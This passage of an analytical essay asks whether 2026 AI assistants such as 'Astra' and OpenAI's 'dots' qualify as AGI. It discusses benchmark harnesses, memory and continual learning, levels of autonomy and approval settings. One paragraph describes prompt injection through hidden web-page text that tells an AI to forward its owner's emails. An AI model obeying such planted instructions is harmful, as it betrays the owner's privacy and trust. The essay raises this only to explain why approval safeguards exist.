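The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, a large improvement in two months. Many reports, including TNW's, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison spread most widely, but it was misleading because the models had used different harnesses.

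### The model's score or the assistant's?

The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve these games in the standard harness. This view has some merit, because a person taking a test uses her own memory and doesn't need a software company to supply one.

But a person who forgot her reasoning after every move, and had only a few notes, would also look like a slow learner. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and keeps it available in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The company's settings also contain no hints about games and let the model use what it has worked out for itself. It therefore seems fair to count the 99.9% as evidence of Astra's ability to learn, as long as readers remember which harness produced the score.

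Some harnesses contribute much more. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, with no change to the model. The team reran games that had gone badly and kept the better result, and the foundation hasn't verified the score.

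Schema gives the model a method that people devised. Under Chollet's formula, that method would count as prior knowledge, which lowers the intelligence we should credit to the system. The method is also less likely to help outside the games, because it relies on a program that predicts what will happen, and nobody can write one for a dispute with a landlord. Remembering one's own reasoning is useful in such a dispute, and with a probate form, as well as in a game.

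TNW complains that an assembled system scored 99.9% while OpenAI sells a model. That is reasonable from a developer who buys access to Astra and has to build the rest. The complaint applies less to someone who subscribes to a dot, because she is buying an assembled system. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole product with its built-in tools, so they would also have reason to prefer the 99.9% score. People who reserve the word AGI for the model have reason to prefer the 62.7% score, or to look for a harness that adds as little as possible without discarding the model's thoughts.

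Neither score settles whether Astra is AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, by the foundation's count. Chollet's colleagues had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI. They called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, both of which the real world often lacks. Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and leaves out many other parts of AGI. Marcus was impressed that Astra built explicit models of how each game worked, and wanted to know how robust that ability was.

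A purpose-built system can do well too. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using software that runs offline. The competition used different games, so that score isn't directly comparable with Astra's. But the win shows that a good result doesn't by itself make a system general. Astra's result means more because the same model can also draft a contract or book a tennis court.

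Astra also appears less cost-efficient than the human players. If the $18,817 covered all 55 games, Astra cost about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Remembering facts, adapting and gaining skill

People say that an assistant "learns" when it does any of three different things. An assistant that orders a child's prescriptions through a clinic's website might remember that the child is allergic to penicillin. It might discover that the "Continue" button works only after it scrolls to the bottom of the page, and use this for the rest of the order. Or, after a year of ordering prescriptions, it might have become better at using any clinic's website, including ones it has never seen.

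**Storing facts** needs no change to the model, because the allergy goes into the harness's store of notes. This can fail if the harness never saves the note, doesn't find it, or finds an old one that is no longer true. LongMemEval (Di Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests memory with 500 questions about long histories of conversations with an assistant. Commercial assistants and models were about 30% less accurate when they had to remember information across many conversations. Those systems are now old, but the test is a good guide to what an owner should check, including how the assistant handles facts that changed later and questions whose answer the user never gave.

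**Adapting within a session** relies on in-context learning. The model's text now contains a record of what happened with the button, which the model can use to choose its next actions. ARC-AGI-3 measures this kind of learning, where progress in 2026 is clearest. In its notes on one game, Astra used a shorthand it had made up, in which "retract10 to2" described a move of one mechanism. In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others to deal with guards and moving patrols.

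Models have also become better at using a long record. In one test, a conversation contains eight very similar requests, and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% on conversations of about 500,000 to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a coding job is longer than that, Codex can let Astra keep notes and search the earlier text, so the model no longer has to rely on a summary that may have left out why a repair failed.

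All this helps only as long as the record lasts. In Forrester's view, "the learning dies with the run". The consultancy still thinks Astra has reached the first of its four stages of AGI, which are competent, independent, strategic, and perhaps superintelligent. A competent AGI can work for days on related tasks, notice gaps in its own knowledge and correct itself, but only within a specific domain and under close supervision. Forrester wrote these criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra, so it can't have fitted them to Astra. But many researchers would hesitate to call a system general if it is effective only in a specific domain, and other definitions of AGI have nothing quite like Forrester's first stage.

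**Gaining lasting skill**, or continual learning, is harder. The most direct method is to train the model further on its own experience, which changes its weights, the internal settings that otherwise stay fixed after training. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried a version of this called SEAL. A small language model read a passage, wrote its own study material about it, and trained on that material. When it then answered questions without seeing the passage, its accuracy rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it learned one passage after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known about it in neural networks since the 1980s.

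Learning is also harder in practice for a personal assistant because its model may serve millions of people. Most people would not want a stranger's assistant to learn from their medical bills. A company could train a small separate add-on for each owner, but it would then have millions of slightly different assistants to test for safety.

An assistant might avoid retraining by saving what it worked out. If Astra can write a maze program during a game, an assistant could write a program for using the clinic's website, save it, and load it next month. The learning would then last beyond the run, contrary to Forrester's remark, and the owner might notice little difference between this and real skill. But if the next clinic's website works differently, the saved program may be useless there, while an experienced person would still know roughly how such sites work.

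Dwarkesh Patel spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his podcast. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he thought the models were hard to use like human workers mainly because they couldn't improve with practice. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. The analogy is strongest for skills that people can't put into words, and much of an assistant's work is easier to explain in writing than playing the saxophone.

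There is little evidence yet that any assistant gains lasting skill. ARC-AGI-3 can't provide it, because the standard harness keeps a model's notes for only one game. The human testers tried about nine games in a session and could carry over what they had learned about such games. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is more than a year old, and the model was tested without a store of notes. Dots are too new for their owners to have seen them change over many months. Forrester thinks current models don't adapt in this way.

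For now, companies mostly add skills before release, as when OpenAI gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments". *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that this practice counts against imminent AGI. It reasons that if models were about to learn on the job, nobody would need to train them in advance to use Excel or a web browser, just as people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. This goes slightly too far, since it can make sense to train a model once in a skill that millions of users need, even if each copy could learn it alone. But advance training can't cover one family's particular arrangements, which are a large part of what a personal assistant has to handle.

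### A small business's taxes

Patel also proposed a practical test in 2025. He bet that by 2028 an AI agent would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to collect receipts from different websites, email people back and forth for missing invoices, and file the return with the IRS. thezvi quotes the bet in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*.

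At the end of 2026 the bet is still open, though AI can do more of the job than it could when Patel made it. Astra can draft a simple return, and early testers' dots have dealt with a bookkeeper's questions and an unsent invoice. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of long tasks on a desktop computer, Astra scored 72.6%, taking roughly 40 minutes a task. That score includes partial credit, and the tasks work without the internet, whereas Patel's agent would have to log in to a dozen real websites and wait for real suppliers to reply. Progress also appears uneven, as TNW reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on a test of banking support by the research firm Artificial Analysis.

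None of these results covers the whole job. An agent that filed a tax return after finding only 95% of the receipts would get the taxes wrong, even though it had done most of the work.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to get a lot of use out of AI that can't learn like a person, because they will reorganize work around what it does well. For example, a business could have every supplier send invoices to a single inbox, which would save much of the work of chasing them. The owner would be happy, but the job would be a worse test of general intelligence because people would have removed some of the difficulty.

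Patel's test also measures stamina and computer use more than lasting skill. An agent could adapt well enough to complete one year's return, then forget everything. The owner would have to give it the same job three years in a row to find out whether it had learned. A good human manager would ask fewer questions the second year, remember which supplier always sends the wrong invoice, and, if the business changed banks in the third year, know where to look.

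## Whether a system that works under a person's direction can be AGI

The general manager in Patel's bet would do the taxes because her employer asked her to, and she might need his signature before filing them. Nobody would conclude from this that she lacked general intelligence. Yet OpenAI's charter includes "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI, and a personal assistant exists to do what its owner wants.

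An owner can direct an assistant by choosing its goals or by approving its steps. A good manager takes her goals from a company's owner but decides most of the steps herself. Hardly any definition of AGI requires a system to choose its own goals. Gubrud's definition requires systems that people could use in factories and armies, where nearly everyone follows orders, and in Legg and Hutter's formula the goal comes from the environment. Working toward someone else's goals is therefore only a weak reason not to call an assistant AGI, but having to ask before it acts might be a stronger one.

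### From tool to agent

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale because they see it as a choice about how people use a system. More capable AI makes higher levels of autonomy workable, but designers and users can still pick a lower one. The table applies the six levels to renewing a car insurance policy and lists the kind of AI that Morris and colleagues think each level is likely to need.

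| Level | Who does what | Renewing the car insurance | AI it is likely to need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | The owner phones for quotes and compares them on paper | None |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and hands over minor chores | She picks a policy and has the AI correct her letter to the insurer | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | She asks which of three policies suits her, and the AI reads them and recommends one | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
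| 3. Collaborator | The two work as equals and agree on goals and tasks | They decide how much cover she needs, then the AI collects quotes while she looks up her past claims | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does small parts | The AI runs the renewal, asks for her mileage, and lets her comment on its choice | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | The AI notices the renewal date, switches insurer and pays, and contacts her only if something unusual comes up | Virtuoso AGI (at least the 99th percentile) or superintelligence |

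Morris and colleagues did not think of assistants as mere tools. Their example of the top level of autonomy is "autonomous AI-powered personal assistants", which they marked "not yet unlocked". They expected fully autonomous assistants to work well only once AI could match the top 1% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. If they were right, a dependable, fully autonomous assistant would be good evidence that AGI already existed.

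That was a prediction about what would succeed, but people can try it sooner. An owner can already give a mediocre assistant full control of her bank account. Morris and colleagues also consider the reverse, writing that "we may develop an AGI, but choose not to deploy it autonomously". They compare this to self-driving cars, since even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, learners will still need to practice, some people will drive for fun, and someone may have to take over if the sensors fail.

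Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities a general system must have, and even their fully autonomous agent "knows when to consult humans". An assistant shows this ability when it asks which of two Annas to invite to dinner, but not when it asks whether to add the dinner to the calendar a minute after its owner told it to. GPT-5 failed nearly half of the Gaia2 scenarios that tested this ability.

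Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further and treat autonomy as something developers can set independently of ability. They imagine one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role changes:

- As an **operator**, she plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms and summarizes what she finds.
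- As a **collaborator**, she edits the agent's plan, gives it the reading and keeps the data analysis.
- As a **consultant**, she answers the agent's questions and comments on its work, but it does the planning.

The next level above these is the approver, and the highest is the observer, whom *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes as only able to monitor the agent. The two scales are easy to mix up because "consultant" refers to the AI in Morris and colleagues' scale but to the person in Feng and colleagues' scale.

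### One system, two verdicts

Suppose an assistant matches the top 1% of skilled adults at nearly every cognitive task, but its owner allows it only to give advice. Morris and colleagues would still call it a Virtuoso AGI, used as a consultant, because they judge a system by what it can do.

If "highly autonomous" describes how a system operates in practice, the same assistant fails the charter's definition when it must ask its owner before acting. It would pass if she changed a setting to let it act without asking, and fail again if she changed the setting back.

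A system can also be highly autonomous without being AGI. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs in the background all day without supervision, but its only tool is a calculator, so it wouldn't qualify as AGI under any definition.

OpenAI's charter doesn't explain what it means by "highly autonomous", but a sensible reading is that the phrase refers to what a system can do without help. Otherwise a system could become AGI, or stop being AGI, because someone changed a setting, which would be strange.

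The setting does matter to anyone who cares about AGI for its economic effects. If each approval takes the owner 30 seconds and she is willing to spend ten minutes a day on them, her assistant can take 20 approved actions a day, however fast it works. At that pace it is a tool in Todd's sense, because it makes one person more productive. Without the limit, the same AI could add to the supply of labor.

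### What a dot can do without asking

OpenAI advertises dots as both independent and under their owner's control. *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything", and one of its headings is "You're always in control". Both can be true because the owner decides in advance which actions need her approval. According to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), she gives a dot its goals and defines what it can do on its own. She can set her preferences through Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before the dot acts. She can also pause it at any time, according to *Getting started with your dot*.

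A dot has the most freedom when it is only reading. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) explains that its background research uses read-only tools. It needs approval for sensitive actions, as *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported at the launch. For the early tester's forgotten invoice, the dot needed his agreement only to send it. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for shopping, in which a feature called Wallet lets people complete purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval.

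Since December 2, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with an owner's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) says the owner approves the login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or she clears the cookies. Her approval covers access to the account, but not everything the dot might do there. If she lets it into her electricity account to download a bill, she may still want it to ask before changing her tariff.

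Other assistants also let users require approval for some actions but not others. OpenAI lets users set ChatGPT to ask before reading or changing anything in a connected app, or to read without asking. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* advises customers to pre-approve the lookups they use often, but to keep approving each deletion or sweeping edit until they feel confident.

OpenAI's first agent, Operator, had less freedom in January 2025. It was supposed to ask before "any significant action", such as placing an order or sending an email. Futurism complained that this undercut the idea of an agent acting on someone's behalf, because the owner had to stay and check its work. Feng and colleagues classed Operator as a level 2 agent, with the user as its collaborator. A dot's owner is closer to an approver, at least for chores like watching an internet bill. This changed partly because the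 models improved and partly because OpenAI decided to let them do more.

### Unable or not allowed

The same software can run with different permissions, and changing them doesn't make the model any better or worse at its job. OpenAI's *Permissions*, for example, describes three modes for ChatGPT's desktop app and Codex, its coding agent. In the default mode, the AI can edit files in its own workspace but asks before going beyond it. In another, an automatic reviewer handles those requests, and a third gives the AI full access.

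An approval rule can still be evidence of an assistant's ability, depending on why the rule exists. One test is whether the owner would still want the assistant to check with her if it never made a mistake. She probably wouldn't want to approve every routine reply to a plumber, so a rule that requires this makes up for a weakness in the assistant. She would still want to approve the sale of her house, because that decision is hers however good the assistant's judgment is, so that rule isn't evidence of what the assistant can do.

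Some of the approvals that dots need clearly exist because of a weakness. A web page can contain hidden text that instructs any AI reading it to do something the AI's owner never asked for, such as forwarding her emails. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but don't remove it. A competent human secretary wouldn't forward her employer's mail because a hotel's website told her to. If a dot has to ask before sending emails partly because it might follow such instructions, then the approval requirement reflects its inability, so far, to send them safely on its own.

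Records of approvals could help show whether an assistant depends on its owner's direction or could work without it. If an owner reads 200 drafts and changes two, her assistant could probably have sent nearly all of them alone. If she changes 40, it still depends on her. But 200 approvals without any changes might only mean that she stopped reading. A better test would be to plant mistakes in some of the drafts and see whether she catches them, or to let the assistant work unsupervised on a simulated inbox.

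Most benchmarks don't separate autonomy from ability, because they measure only how often an agent completes a task by itself. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to measure the two separately, with tests in which a user can take part. For example, an assistant that succeeds 95% of the time when it can ask its owner one question, but 60% of the time when it can't ask any, is capable but not very autonomous.

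### Could a "personal AGI" meet OpenAI's own charter?

In their June 2026 plan, which promises everyone a personal AGI, Altman and Pachocki write that OpenAI does not want systems that "replace human judgment about what matters". They expect people to keep "setting direction, making tradeoffs, applying judgment", and they call automating everything unfulfilling and "dangerous".

Having people set the direction doesn't conflict with the charter, since a manager can be highly autonomous and still take her goals from someone else. Tradeoffs are harder to reserve for people because they come up in the middle of a job. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to find a care home for her father. It compares fees, reads inspection reports, books visits and fills in the forms, then finds that the home with the best nursing is two hours away from all his friends. Under the plan, she should decide whether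 better nursing or being near his friends matters more.

The assistant does no worse than a person in this case, because a professional care manager would also leave that decision to the family. But many people are paid to make such decisions. A head teacher decides whether to cut music or German, and an editor decides which story leads the front page. A system that always handed these decisions back to a person couldn't do either job by itself.

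Suppose every job takes 40 hours a week, and four of those hours go to judgments of this kind. If a system did the work of the other 36 hours better than people, it would do 90% of the world's paid work but no complete job. The system could pass if the charter's "most economically valuable work" is measured in hours, but it would fail on Todd's reading, which counts jobs for which an employer would rather hire the AI than a person. It might also fail if "most" refers to wages, because those four hours could be the best paid.

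OpenAI could also build a system that is able to make all these decisions but is designed to leave them to its owner. That system would meet the charter's definition if the definition is about ability, and it would also fit the plan. Altman and Pachocki don't say whether they intend this. A weaker assistant that handed back decisions because it was bad at them would look much the same to its owner as this system would.

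Another of the plan's goals, an automated AI researcher, is closer to the charter's definition of AGI. OpenAI wants it to "increasingly automate the research process itself" while remaining "steerable" and "accountable". Such a system would do highly skilled paid work with little supervision, although in a single field. Yet of the plan's three goals, only the personal product has AGI in its name.

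Keeping people in charge may be worthwhile even if the system then falls short of a definition of AGI. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the risks grow as agents need less input from their users. If that is right, requiring AGI to be fully autonomous defines it as something nobody should build. The charter requires only that AGI be "highly autonomous", which leaves room for an owner who can step in.

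### Many services instead of one agent

An assistant might be able to help with almost everything without being an agent. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed thinking of very advanced AI as a large collection of services, which he called comprehensive AI services. Earlier writers had mostly imagined it as a single mind pursuing its own goals.

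LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as producing a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time, and contrasts it with an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. By that definition, "find me a cheaper internet deal by Friday" is a request for a service, while "keep my household costs down" is a job for an agent.

A household could get very broad help from services alone. One might translate a letter, another work out a tax bill, and a third compare flights, each stopping when it had delivered its result. Drexler's services also include AI research and development, so if nobody had built a service for probate forms, a development service could produce one, and the list would have no fixed end. The calendar, budget planner and symptom checker behind one chat window can't produce new services this way, so that system would be narrow however many programs somebody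 added.

In a 2018 talk published on the Effective Altruism website, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in his term serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He avoided "AGI" because "when people say AGI they mean AGI agent". He expected people to build agents, but as one kind of product among many. The EA Forum quotes him as denying that agents are a "natural or necessary engine of progress". If he is right that people take "AGI" to mean an agent, then using it for an assistant that works under a person's direction makes the assistant sound more independent than it is.

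*Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah's (2019) summary of the report, describes services that each specialize in a task such as translation or medical diagnosis. That part is outdated, since one language model now does both. But a language model still resembles a service in that it takes in some text, produces a reply and stops. The harness turns a series of these short runs into something that pursues a goal for weeks.

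Critics of Drexler's approach doubt that people will be content with services. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, wrote that services might be safer and easier to control, but that some researchers still worried about superintelligent agents. The writer Gwern Branwen had already given reasons for this worry in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that an AI that has to wait for a person to act on its advice will lose to one that acts on its own, and that an agent can also improve faster by choosing what to learn from.

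Dividing up the work can also hurt performance. On Gaia2, GPT-5 did much worse when it had to go through other AI agents than when it searched the phone's apps itself, though different mixes of tasks may explain some of the gap. But the system with the best score on GAIA's secret questions combined several models.

An agent may also appear even if the big AI companies sell only services. Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw alone, and it can run on models that companies rent out one request at a time. OpenClaw shows how little work it takes to turn a service into a general agent, though it doesn't refute Drexler's claim that people could get broad help without one.
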